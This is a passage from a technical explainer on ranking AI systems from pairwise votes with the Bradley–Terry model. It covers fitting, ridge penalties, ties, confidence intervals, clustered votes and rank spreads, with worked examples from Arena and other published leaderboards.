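On simulated records with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it needed about 12 passes, while Zermelo's needed about 1,270. On 247,531 judgements of which of two photographed people was older, it needed 22 passes, compared with 911 for Zermelo's.

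The faster update works reliably only if the software changes one strength at a time and uses each new value immediately. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that it can fail to converge if all strengths change simultaneously. For example, suppose system A has a 60–40 record against system B. The update sets A's strength to 1.5 times B's old strength and B's strength to two-thirds of A's old strength. If both start at 1 and change simultaneously, the ratio of A's strength to B's alternates between 2.25 and 1 and never reaches the correct 1.5. If A changes first and B then uses A's new value, the ratio is 1.5 after one pass.

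Fitting speed seldom matters for a leaderboard with a few hundred systems. Newton's method uses the curvature of the likelihood as well as its slope. According to Newman, it is typically the fastest method for small groups, but the computation per step grows with the cube of the number of systems.

### When no finite solution exists

Suppose a new system D enters the example, meets only C, and wins all ten votes. The likelihood of those votes is p¹⁰, where p is the modeled probability that D beats C. This likelihood keeps rising toward 1 as D's lead grows, and D's expected wins equal its ten observed wins only if p is exactly 1, so the maximum-likelihood lead is infinite. If D had lost one of the ten votes, its estimated lead over C would be ln 9 in log-odds, or 382 Elo points.

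L. R. Ford stated the general condition in 1957. Finite, unique scores exist only if every way of splitting the systems into two groups leaves at least one win in each direction between the groups. An undefeated or winless system breaks this condition, and a whole group can too. If five new systems win every vote against the older ones, the gap between the two groups is infinite, even if each new system has lost to another new one. If two groups are never compared, any gap between them fits the votes equally well.

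Software does not always flag the problem, and may print as a score whatever large number it has reached when it meets its tolerance or its limit on passes. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, recommend checking before fitting. The analyst draws an arrow from each winner to each system it has beaten at least once. If paths of arrows lead from X to Y and back, their fitted gap is finite. If a path leads only from X to Y, the fitted chance that X wins is 100%. If there is no path either way, the votes do not determine the chance. After the analyst removes the votes with fitted probabilities of 0 or 1, the rest have an ordinary solution. In the example, A, B and C keep their scores of 70, 0 and −70, and the votes show only that D ranks above C and every system C has a path to. Since C has beaten both A and B, D ranks first,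 based only on ten votes against the weakest system.

Large leaderboards rarely have an undefeated system, because even a weak system wins some votes. Undefeated systems are more likely when analysts split the data. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 language models working as data analysts from 2,038 votes, an average of 31 per pair. It then refitted the Bradley–Terry model to the votes in which users had ticked a particular reason, such as "better charts", which left far fewer votes per pair. Resampling can also make a system undefeated. If a system has lost only once, about 37% of bootstrap samples leave out that loss and give the system an infinite score.

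### Ridge penalties and fictitious votes

The usual repair is a ridge penalty, a charge for scores that are far from zero. Sun and colleagues maximise

ℓ − (λ/2) Σ θ_i²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Glickman omits the ½, so λ = 0.5 in Glickman's formula equals λ = 1 here.) Because the penalty grows without limit, the best scores are always finite. It also fixes the overall level, since scores that average zero have the smallest sum of squares.

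With the penalty, each system's observed wins exceed its expected wins by λθ_i, so the model predicts slightly too few wins for strong systems and slightly too many for weak ones. The next table shows the effect on two systems compared only ten times, with the same one winning every time, and on the 300-vote example.

| λ | Lead after ten straight wins | Implied chance of winning the next vote | Gap between neighbours in the 300-vote example |
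|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,722 points | 99.995% | 69.8 points |
| 0.01 | 1,013 points | 99.7% | 69.8 points |
| 1 | 370 points | 89.4% | 68.8 points |
| 10 | 117 points | 66.3% | 60.8 points |

The penalty largely determines the undefeated system's score, because the ten votes show which system is ahead but put no upper limit on its lead. With the 300 votes, a penalty of 1 lowers the estimate by only one point. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), a study of rankings on several criteria at once, uses a penalty coefficient of 0.00000001 and raises it to 0.0001 if a score exceeds 20 log-odds units or the systems fall into separate groups. The larger coefficient keeps the computation running, but ten straight wins would still produce a lead of more than 1,600 points, which is too large to take literally.

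A penalty also shrinks the scores of systems with few votes more than those of systems with many. Suppose two systems each win 75% of their votes against opponents with a score of zero, one in 20 votes and the other in 2,000. Plain maximum likelihood puts both at 191 points. With λ = 1, the system with 20 votes drops to 152 and the one with 2,000 drops to 190. This caution is reasonable if most new systems are close to average, but it will usually underrate a strong new system until it has more votes.

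The ridge penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that assumes, before any votes are seen, that each true score comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√λ. The penalised scores are the most probable ones given this prior and the votes. With λ = 1, the standard deviation is one unit of log-odds, or 174 points.

Analysts can get a similar effect by adding fictitious votes. Newman gives each system one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent of average strength. A system with ten wins and no losses against average opponents then has a record of 11–1, and its score is ln 11, or 417 points. Glickman calls this opponent a phantom player and lets the analyst choose how much weight its votes carry. A ridge penalty grows with the square of the score, but the phantom's pull toward the average levels off at extreme scores, so the phantom restrains those scores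 less.

Glickman's other version adds δ wins to each side of every pair. An analyst can choose δ by judging how likely A is to win again if A has beaten B once and nothing else is known. A probability of two in three gives δ = 1, and 99% gives δ = 1/98. Cross-validation can instead set the strength of the penalty by hiding some of the votes and testing which value predicts them best. On the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, both kinds of fictitious game closely reproduced the ridge scores after tuning, so the amount of regularisation mattered more than its form.

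### Counting a tie as half a win

Many voting sites let judges declare a tie, but the Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for ties. The usual convention is to count a tie as half a win and half a loss for each system. A record of 50 wins for A, 30 for B and 20 ties then becomes 60–40, the same as the A–B record in the example. Elo does the same by setting the outcome S to 0.5. If the software accepts only wins and losses, an analyst can enter every vote twice with a weight of one half, recording a tie as one win for each system. Without the half weights, the scores are still right, but the software counts twice as many votes as were cast.

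With half-wins, the fitted 60% is A's expected share of the points, although A wins only 50% of the votes. Butler and Whelan note that half-wins violate the model's assumption that each vote has two possible outcomes. They consider them workable for estimating strengths but less so for estimating probabilities.

The convention also makes gaps smaller than they would be without the ties. Without the 20 ties, A's record is 50–30 and its lead is 89 points instead of 70. Both leads are valid, but the larger one describes only the votes in which the judge had a preference, while the smaller one describes all the votes. Two leaderboards that handle ties differently will therefore show different leads, and systems that often tie will look closer on the one that counts ties. Using a model with a separate parameter for ties removes the need to choose between counting them this way and leaving them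 out.

A tie also counts as half a loss, so a single tie gives an otherwise undefeated system a finite score. Ten wins and one tie against the same opponent count as 10.5 wins and 0.5 losses, which gives a lead of 529 points.

### Arena's change in December 2023

Arena had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 systems when it replaced Elo updates with a Bradley–Terry fit. LMSYS explained that ratings from the ordinary Elo updates had varied considerably from the start. The team had tried to find a K small enough to keep ratings stable but large enough for new systems to climb quickly, and eventually settled on averaging ratings over 1,000 shuffled orders of the votes.

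The averages were stable, but the team also used the spread of the 1,000 ratings as a margin of error. That spread shows how much the rating from a single pass through the votes varies. The leaderboard published the average, which is much steadier, so LMSYS concluded that the intervals had been too wide. For two equal systems at K = 4, the single-pass interval is the ±52 points calculated earlier. With 5,000 votes between them, the interval for the maximum-likelihood gap is about ±10 points.

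LMSYS justified the switch by two differences from chess: Arena stores every vote, and most of its systems are static. When the team ranked dated versions of commercial systems separately, the March version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a 49-point lead that corresponds to winning about 57% of votes.

A change in the system might explain the gap, but LMSYS listed other possibilities. The voters and their prompts could have changed over the summer, and the March version had left the site before many of the newer systems arrived. To investigate, the team put the March version back online and collected about 1,000 new votes, in which it still performed strongly. A Bradley–Terry fit to all votes cannot separate these explanations by itself, because it treats votes from May and November as samples of the same contest.

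The new rankings and average ratings were very close to the old ones. This is expected because averaging Elo over many vote orders approximates the maximum-likelihood fit. The margins of error improved most, with visibly wider intervals for systems with few votes than for established ones.

### Four methods on the same votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares Elo, Glicko, Bradley–Terry and a Markov chain method. The Markov chain method moves an imaginary walker from system to system, usually towards the winner of a randomly chosen vote, and ranks the systems by how often the walker visits them.

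The human votes came from two sets. The Arena set had 244,978 votes on 57 systems, with 954 to 30,416 votes per system. The SLAM set, from a controlled evaluation, had 2,858 votes on 11 systems, with 501 to 529 per system.

They tested transitivity on trios in which A won most of its votes against B, and B won most of its votes against C. A method passed on a trio if its final ranking had the order A, B, C. To test prediction, they fitted each method to 75% of the votes and forecast the number of wins in the other 25%.

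| Method | Trios in the right order, Arena | Trios in the right order, SLAM | Prediction score (F1), Arena | Prediction score (F1), SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley–Terry preserved the most trios on both sets. Its margin is wide on Arena but small on SLAM, where 11 systems form only 165 trios and its lead over Glicko is at most six. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking can affect nine trios, which is more than that lead. The test also assumes that the system with the majority of a pair's votes is the better one, however narrow the majority. SLAM has about 52 votes per pair, and a system that would win 55% of votes in the long run loses the majority of 52 roughly a quarter of the time.

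Bradley–Terry predicted the Arena votes less well than Elo and Glicko did. Daynauth and colleagues attribute this to uneven win–loss records, which they say lead the fit to overestimate strong systems. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Its F1 score was 0.82 under Bradley–Terry, 0.95 under Elo and 0.96 under Glicko. They compare this overestimation to the known bias of logistic regression when one outcome is very rare.

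That explanation is doubtful. A maximum-likelihood fit makes each system's expected wins equal its observed wins on the votes used for fitting, so it cannot overstate GPT-4 Turbo's total wins on those votes. Nearly 4,000 losses are also too many to count as statistically rare.

The scoring rule raises further doubts. F1 here is twice the smaller of the forecast and actual numbers of wins, divided by their sum. GPT-4 Turbo won 76% of its votes overall, so even a forecast that it would win every vote would score about 0.86. Overestimating its strength therefore cannot bring the score down to 0.82 on that record. The overall figures are averages over pairs, so a pair with three votes counts as much as a pair with 3,000, which may have contributed. A mistake in converting scores to win probabilities is also possible.

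Other evidence suggests a much smaller difference. Liu and colleagues found that averaged Elo ratings and a maximum-likelihood fit predicted almost equally well. In Daynauth and colleagues' own rankings, Elo and Bradley–Terry had a rank correlation of 0.94 on the Arena votes and 0.95 on SLAM, where 1 means identical order.

Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo because its results depended heavily on K. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley–Terry for the rest, partly because it has no settings to tune. The plain maximum-likelihood fit has none, but a small or lopsided set of votes may need a ridge penalty, and the strength of that penalty is a setting to tune.

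## Standard errors and confidence intervals for the scores

A maximum-likelihood fit puts the scores at the peak of the likelihood, and the curvature of the peak shows how precisely the votes determine them. When the peak is flat, very different scores fit the votes almost equally well. The more sharply the likelihood falls on either side, the narrower this range of scores becomes. In the 300-vote example, A leads B by 70 points, with a 95% margin of error of 57 points calculated from the curvature.

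### What one vote contributes

The slope of a vote's log-likelihood with respect to the gap between the two systems' scores is S − p, and it falls at the rate p(1 − p) as the gap widens. This rate, called the information in the vote, depends on how evenly matched the systems are but not on which one won.

| Lead in points | Chance that the leader wins | Information per vote | Votes that equal 100 votes between equals |
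|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.230 | 109 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.183 | 137 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.083 | 303 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 0.010 | 2,550 |

Votes between badly mismatched systems add little, because the result is nearly certain in advance.

At the true gap, each vote's slope S − p has mean zero and variance p(1 − p), so the total slope over n independent votes has variance I = n p(1 − p). The fitted gap is where the total slope is zero. Each unit of gap changes the total slope by I, so the fitted gap differs from the true gap by the total slope at the true gap divided by I. This error has variance I/I² = 1/I, so the standard error is 1/√I. In large samples the error is approximately normal, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

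The 100 direct votes between A and B have p = 0.599, so their information is 100p(1 − p) = 24.0. The standard error of the score difference is 0.204 in log-odds, or 35 Elo points, and the 95% interval is 70 ± 70 points.

### How indirect votes help

The other 200 votes narrow this interval because they compare both A and B with C. Adding the A–C gap to the C–B gap gives another estimate of the A–B gap. Its variance is the sum of the variances of the two gaps, 1/21.4 + 1/24.0 = 0.0885, which corresponds to information of 11.3. The two estimates of the A–B gap come from separate votes, so their information adds, for a total of 35.3. The standard error falls to 0.168, or 29 points, and the interval becomes 70 ± 57, which corresponds to a win rate for A between 52% and 68%.

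The variance of a fitted gap works like resistance in an electrical circuit. Each pair of systems is a resistor whose resistance is the variance of the gap estimated from that pair's votes alone, and the variance of the fitted gap between any two systems is the total resistance between them. In the example, the 200 indirect votes reduce the variance as much as about 47 direct votes would. This assumes that the odds of A beating B equal the odds of A beating C times the odds of C beating B. If that is false, the indirect votes pull the estimated A–B gap towards a wrong value but still reduce its calculated variance.

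### How many votes a small lead needs

Suppose one system is truly 10 points better than another. For a 95% interval of 10 ± 10, the standard error must be 5.1 points, or 0.029 in log-odds. With information of 0.25 per vote, that takes about 4,600 direct votes. About half the time, the estimated lead will still fall below 10 points and the interval will include zero. Raising the chance that the interval excludes zero to 80% takes about twice as many votes.

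| True lead | Direct votes for an interval that just excludes zero | Direct votes for an 80% chance of excluding zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 18,600 | 37,900 |
| 10 points | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 1,160 | 2,400 |
| 50 points | 190 | 390 |
| 100 points | 50 | 100 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. If a leaderboard of 230 systems relied on direct votes alone, it would need 4,600 for each of its 26,335 pairs, or about 122 million in total. With indirect votes included, about 40 votes per pair estimate every gap as precisely as 4,600 direct votes would, if the systems are closely matched and all pairs meet equally often. That is about 9,200 votes per system and 1.06 million in total.

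### Why a difference needs its own interval

Leaderboards usually print one interval per system, but the votes determine only differences between scores. The printed interval therefore depends on how the analyst fixed the overall level. The table shows three choices for the 300-vote example:

| Level fixed by | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's score set to 0 | 70 ± 57 | 0 | −70 ± 57 |
| C's score set to 0 | 140 ± 59 | 70 ± 57 | 0 |
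| Average set to 0 | 70 ± 34 | 0 ± 33 | −70 ± 34 |

All three rows come from the same fit, and in each the lead of A over B is 70 ± 57. A fixed system has no margin of error because its score is zero by definition, so every other system's interval includes its uncertainty. LMSYS, in its 2024 paper on Arena, sets the first system's score to zero. If the fixed system has only 100 votes against closely matched opponents, its uncertainty is about ±68 points. A rival with 10,000 votes would then also get an interval of about ±68, although its position relative to the other systems is known to within 7 points.

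Readers cannot recover the interval for a difference between two scores from the two printed intervals alone, because the errors are correlated. With C's score fixed, the errors in A's and B's scores have a correlation of about +0.5, since both include the uncertainty about C. Combining ±59 and ±57 as if they were independent gives ±82, which is too wide. With the average score fixed instead, the correlation is about −0.5, and the same calculation on the intervals from that case gives ±47, which is too narrow. With hundreds of systems and a fixed average, the correlation is usually close to zero.

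Checking whether two intervals overlap is also an unreliable way to tell whether two systems differ. If two systems are 35 points apart and have independent intervals of ±20, the intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is 35 ± 28, which excludes zero. A leaderboard can avoid the problem by publishing the full table of variances and covariances, or the intervals for the differences that readers care about.

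Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use a shortcut that needs no such table. They add up p(1 − p) over all of a system's votes and take the inverse as the variance of its score. For A in the example, this gives ±51, compared with ±34 for the exact calculation with a fixed average. The shortcut works better for large fields. With 230 closely matched systems that all meet equally often, its standard errors are within 1% of the exact ones. But it ignores the uncertainty in the opponents' scores, so its intervals are too narrow for a system whose opponents have few votes.

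### Inverse information, sandwich and bootstrap

The inverse-information method extends the calculation used so far from one gap to all the scores. The software arranges the information from every pair in a matrix and inverts it to get the variances and covariances of the scores. This method assumes that the model's win probabilities are right, because it takes the variance of each outcome to be p(1 − p). It also assumes that the votes are independent.

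The sandwich estimate uses the votes to estimate the variance of the slopes. For a single gap, it replaces 1/I with V/I², where V is the sum of (S − p)² over the votes. For all the scores together, it places a matrix of squared slopes between two copies of the inverse information matrix, hence the name. When the model is right and the votes are independent, V is close to I and the two methods give similar results. The sandwich estimate doesn't require the logistic curve to be right, but its basic form still requires independent votes.

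The sandwich estimate is particularly useful for Arena because LMSYS weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site chose that pair of models, so that every pair counts equally however often it appeared. A vote with a weight of 10 adds ten times as much information as an ordinary vote, but the slope of its log-likelihood has 100 times the variance. The inverse information would count that vote as ten separate votes, while the sandwich estimate counts it as one vote with a large weight.

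The bootstrap gives confidence intervals without the standard-error formulas. As in the Elo bootstrap, the interval is the middle 95% of the scores from resampled votes, but here the full Bradley–Terry model is refitted to each resample. A variant called the pivot bootstrap takes the difference between each refitted score and the original estimate, then subtracts these differences from the original estimate to form the interval. This matters when the refitted scores are skewed. The bootstrap assumes that the resampled units are independent and representative. It does not require the logistic curve to be right, but a system that is undefeated in a resample has no finite maximum-likelihood score.

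| Method | Must the logistic curve be right? | What must be independent? | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse information | Yes | Votes | Few votes, weighted votes |
| Sandwich | No | Votes, or groups of votes | Few votes or few groups |
| Bootstrap | No | Whatever each resample redraws | Undefeated systems, few groups |

None of these intervals shows whether the model fits. The altered record from the previous section, in which the three systems beat one another in a cycle, has the same fitted scores as the original and therefore the same inverse-information interval of ±57. Its sandwich interval for A's lead over B is ±54. Neither width is unusual, even though the model predicts the wrong winner between A and C.

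### Ties and doubled votes

Entering every vote twice to handle ties, without giving each copy half weight, doubles the information. Every standard error computed from the inverse information is then too small by a factor of √2, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time. In the example, the interval for A's lead shrinks from ±57 to ±41.

Giving each row a weight of one half makes the total weight equal the number of votes. The resulting inverse-information intervals are slightly too wide when there are many ties, because half-wins vary less than wins and losses. With 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the doubled list gives a lead of 70 ± 49 points, and half weights give ±70. The sandwich estimate applied to the 100 original votes gives ±62, and it handles ties correctly because it uses the actual spread of the outcomes. A bootstrap also gives the right width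 if it resamples the original votes and duplicates them afterwards, but resampling rows from the doubled list repeats the √2 error.

### Arena's tests of its intervals

LMSYS tested the coverage of the sandwich intervals by simulation in the 2024 paper. For each simulated leaderboard, the team drew true scores from a U-shaped distribution between 0 and 1, generated votes, fitted the model and checked whether the intervals contained the true scores. Over 20 trials, coverage centred on the stated level regardless of the number of systems, though the intervals widened as that number grew.

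The votes in this simulation were independent and came from the Bradley–Terry model itself, so the results show only that the formulas work when every assumption holds. They do not test the sandwich estimate on votes that depart from the logistic curve, or measure the effect of one person casting many votes. Twenty trials measure each system's coverage only in steps of five percentage points. The main simulation placed all systems within 174 points of one another, a narrower range than the 311 points of Arena's first table, although the paper reports similar results for other settings.

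LMSYS chose the sandwich method over the pivot bootstrap because its intervals were smaller in large samples. In a replay of 213,576 real votes, the sandwich intervals were more stable than the bootstrap intervals, and they started out wider but became slightly narrower than the bootstrap intervals as votes accumulated. LMSYS widened both sets of intervals so that all of them would hold at once, which claims about ranks require. Both methods' intervals then contained the full-data scores every time, though LMSYS notes that coverage is less meaningful in the replay because the "true" scores came from the same votes. The two sets of intervals often looked the same when plotted, so the choice of method matters much less than whether the votes are independent.

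### Choosing which pairs to compare

A site that controls its pairings can use its votes more efficiently. LMSYS proposed choosing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the interval for that pair's win rate:

√(variance / n) − √(variance / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has. For large n, the difference is approximately proportional to 1/n^1.5, so a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as an equally variable pair with 400 votes.

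The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the real votes and used it to simulate new ones. Estimating the table of win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random pairing, 54% more. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing, only 5% more. The rule probably helps less with the scores partly because each score uses votes from matches against every opponent, so random pairing already works well. Each win rate in the table depends only on votes for that pair, so pairs with few votes remain uncertain.

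Oyarhoseini and colleagues choose pairs to compare by estimating how much one more vote would reduce the variance of a target system's score. Their method needed fewer added votes than an Arena-style rule to reduce that system's uncertainty. The method suits an operator who needs a precise score for one new system.

Choosing pairs according to earlier results complicates the theory. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual analysis assumes the choice of pairs does not depend on the systems' strengths. Arena has favoured closely matched pairs, which breaks that assumption. The large-sample result that LMSYS gives for its win-rate table requires that every pair keep some minimum chance of selection and that these chances converge over time. A site that keeps adding and retiring systems meets the second condition only approximately.

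### What published rankings resample and print

Published rankings differ in what they resample and how they report the result, even when they all label it "95% CI". *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) ranks image and video generators by public vote. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models that answer researchers' questions from scientific papers. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests 29 language models on multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance and, instead of collecting votes, counts a win whenever one model answers correctly and another does not. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* ranks snapshots of language models taken during training to compare the judges that trained them.

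| Source | Data | Each resample redraws | Resamples | Intervals shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Over 9,000 votes in three tasks | Votes | 100 | Lowest and highest refit |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20,832 votes | Votes | 100 | In an appendix only |
| De Silva and colleagues | 633,252 wins and losses | Questions | 500 | 95% interval for each system |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Stored wins and losses | Rows | 200 | 95% interval for each gap |

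GenAI Arena (Jiang and colleagues) reports sandwich standard errors, but the procedure it describes is a bootstrap. The model is refitted 100 times on resampled votes, and the lowest and highest ratings become the bounds of the interval. With normal errors, those extremes lie on average about 2.5 standard errors from the centre, so the interval is about 28% wider than a 95% interval. The interval also widens as the number of refits grows, and with 1,000 refits the extremes would lie about 3.2 standard errors from the centre.

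They also enter every vote twice to handle ties. If the refits drew from the doubled list, their spread would be too small by a factor of √2. The two departures would then partly cancel, leaving bounds about 1.8 standard errors from the centre. Even so, the printed intervals are too wide for PlayGround V2.5's 8-point lead in the image ranking to mean much. It scored 1122, with bounds of +19 and −20, and FLUX.1-dev scored 1114, with bounds of +45 and −42.

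The main SciArena table gives scores to a tenth of a point without margins of error. Claude-4.1-Opus is second at 1126.4 with 341 votes, and GPT-5 is third at 1122.5 with 357. If their opponents are closely matched and have precisely known scores, the information formula gives a margin of about ±37 points for each system and ±52 for the difference between them, which is only 3.9 points. The table also splits the scores by four scientific disciplines. GPT-5.1 has only 200 votes, so an even split would leave about 50 per discipline and a margin of about ±96 points for each discipline score.

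DiagnosticIQ computes its intervals by resampling whole questions, which is a sound choice because each question produces about a hundred wins and losses that all depend on how hard it is. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 1727 (interval 1711 to 1742) and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 1698 (interval 1684 to 1714). De Silva and colleagues describe these as non-overlapping, but the two intervals overlap from 1711 to 1714.

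A larger problem, which the paper itself identifies, is that the questions are not independent. The 5,180 questions used for this analysis come from only 118 maintenance rules, or about 44 per rule, and a model that recognises a rule tends to answer all its questions correctly. Treating each rule as one observation made the accuracy intervals 3.2 times as wide and raised the p-value of a test between the top two models from 0.15 to 0.51. If the Bradley–Terry intervals widened by the same factor, the ±15 points would become about ±50, well over the 29-point gap between Claude and Gemini.

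The paper's estimate of about 130 independent observations for the effective sample is probably too low. Intervals 3.2 times as wide imply about ten times the variance, or roughly 500 independent questions. The figure of 130 comes from a correlation of 0.896 between answers to questions from the same rule. At 75% accuracy, a correlation that high would require a standard deviation of about 0.41 in accuracy between rules, but the paper reports 0.222. The comparison based on whole rules does not use the correlation, so the conclusion that the top models cannot be separated still holds.

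The reward model study bootstraps the gap between two training methods directly, so it does not have to combine two separate intervals. In eight matched settings, it compares policies trained by judges that give only a verdict with policies trained by judges that reason first, using the highest score each policy reached during training. The policies trained by verdict-only judges scored higher in seven settings, and in five of those the 95% interval for the gap was above zero. One gap was 302 points, with an interval of 158 to 573.

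The highest of several dozen noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so the study also averages each run's best five. The gap between these averages was 243 points, with a narrower interval of 189 to 343. The study repeats the selection in each resample, so the interval includes some of the uncertainty about which snapshots were best.

The study states that its intervals treat every stored win or loss as independent, although some share a prompt or a response, or come from one ranking broken into pairs. The stored table lacks the identifiers needed to group those rows. The study also notes that the intervals leave out variation from generating new responses, training with new random seeds, changing the judge, choosing another reference system or redesigning the tournament. Most published intervals have similar omissions.

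### Many votes from one person

Votes cast by the same person reflect that person's tastes, so they are not independent. Suppose two systems, A and B, are equally good overall and receive 1,000 votes, 100 from each of ten people, and each person's chance of preferring A varies around 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Treating the votes as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±22 Elo points for the gap between the two scores. The correct margin is about ±48, because the result depends heavily on which ten people voted. The ±22 interval would contain the true gap only about 62% of the time.

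The general formula multiplies the variance by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. In the example, ρ is 0.04, but with m = 100 the design effect is almost 5, so the 1,000 votes give about as much information as 200 independent ones. Collecting more votes from the same ten people would barely reduce the standard errors.

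On a large site, the effect on any one system is usually smaller. A person who casts 100 votes spread evenly over 50 systems judges each system about four times, which gives a design effect of about 1.12 with the same correlation. Arena's 243,329 votes up to January 2024 came from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. A few users may have voted much more often, which matters most if they concentrated on particular systems. SciArena's first phase involved 102 trained researchers. If they cast most of its 20,832 votes, they averaged as many as 200 each.

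The remedy is to resample people, keeping each person's votes together. This requires a record of who cast each vote, which public data often lack. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* treats every vote as a separate user because the Arena data set does not identify voters. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, bootstraps single votes 1,000 times and warns that this cannot account for people who vote repeatedly. It also resamples whole weeks as a check on changes over time, but says that this does not replace grouping by user.

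Arena screens out some unusual users. LMSYS compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs and flags the user if the combined pattern is too improbable. In a test on 25 users with repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal users, a strict setting flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. This screening does not correct the intervals for honest users who vote often.

### Many votes on one prompt

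In benchmarks with a fixed set of prompts, an unusual prompt can favour one system in every comparison, and adding judges or pairs does not average this away. Readers usually want to know how much the scores would vary with new prompts as well as new votes, which can be estimated by resampling whole prompts. Resampling single votes only estimates how much the scores would vary with new votes on the same prompts.

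*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, gave four models the same scientific literature in each of 200 prompts. Comparing the four proposals for each prompt produced six pairs, or 1,200 in total. To estimate the uncertainty in the scores, the study refitted the Bradley–Terry model 10,000 times, redrawing single pairs each time, and another 10,000 times, redrawing whole prompts.

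| Model | Interval width, redrawing pairs | Interval width, redrawing prompts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.268 | 0.299 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.248 | 0.302 | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 0.245 | 0.311 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.277 | 0.333 | 20% |

The widths are in log-odds. An interval 27% wider means the 1,200 pairs carry about as much information as 740 independent ones. The four models kept the same order in every resample, so the extra uncertainty did not affect the ranking, but it easily could for models with closer scores.

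The sandwich estimate can group votes too. In *RankJudge*, many language-model judges evaluate each pair of conversations, and an ambiguous pair can mislead many of them at once. The paper's formula adds the slopes within each conversation pair before squaring. Suppose ten judges all get one pair wrong and each slope is −0.5. Squaring each slope and then adding gives 2.5, while adding first gives −5, which squares to 25. The shared mistake therefore contributes ten times as much variance under the grouped formula. Grouping needs a reasonably large number of groups to work well, so 200 prompts are enough but ten voters are too few.

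### Systems that change

The intervals also assume that a system stays the same while people vote on it. Suppose Arena had recorded its two dated versions of GPT-4, which scored 49 points apart, under one name, with 5,000 votes for each version. If the gap was real, the fit would give a score about halfway between them. Against closely matched opponents with precisely known scores, the margin of error would be about ±7 points, so the interval would exclude both versions' scores. More votes would only narrow it.

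Arena ranks dated versions of a system separately, which helps only when the company announces the change. Otherwise the analyst can compare scores from different periods or resample whole weeks, as the Compar:IA study does. If a system changed partway through, its results will vary more from week to week than random voting would explain, and resampling weeks will give wider intervals than resampling single votes. Changes in the voters or their prompts can produce the same pattern.

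Fang and colleagues describe an extension that lets each score vary over time. The extension can track gradual changes, but it divides the votes among more parameters, so the score at any one date is less certain than a single score for the whole period.

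## How secure a place in the ranking is

A system's rank depends on every other system's score as well as its own, so the rank would be uncertain even if the system's own score had no error, because the other scores are uncertain. An interval for a rank therefore has to combine the intervals of many systems.

### Arena's rank spreads

In 2025 LMArena (the site's name at the time) began printing a "rank spread" beside each system's place. The spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the systems' score intervals allow:

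best rank = 1 + the number of rivals whose whole interval lies above the system's interval

worst rank = 1 + the number of rivals whose upper end lies above the system's lower end

Take three systems with scores of 1500, 1485 and 1478, each ±10:

| System | Interval | Rivals wholly above it | Rivals whose upper end is above its lower end | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1490–1510 | none | B | 1–2 |
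| B | 1475–1495 | none | A, C | 1–3 |
| C | 1468–1488 | A | A, B | 2–3 |

A system's best rank is the one it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every rival's true score were at the bottom of its own. Its worst rank is the one it would have in the reverse case.

LMArena also considers two systems tied if their rank spreads overlap. Spreads can overlap even when the intervals do not. In the table, A and C count as tied because their spreads share rank 2, although A's whole interval lies above C's.

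Before the change, the site printed only the best rank in the spread, which gave high ranks to systems with few votes. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a table dated 21 December with 52,096 votes on 178 systems, has a Baidu system in first place on 179 votes, with a score of 1503 ± 47 and a rank spread of 1–38. The second-place system has a score of 1502 ± 31 and a spread of 1–27, so the intervals of 26 rivals reach above its lower end, 1471. No system in the table has a higher lower end, so no interval lies wholly above that of any of these 27 systems. The old display would therefore have put all 27 in joint first place.

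Larger samples narrow the spreads, but unevenly. The rows below come from Arena's main text leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The system names come from the list Arena (2026) published on 22 November, where each system can be identified by its maker, price and score.

| Place | System | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
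| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
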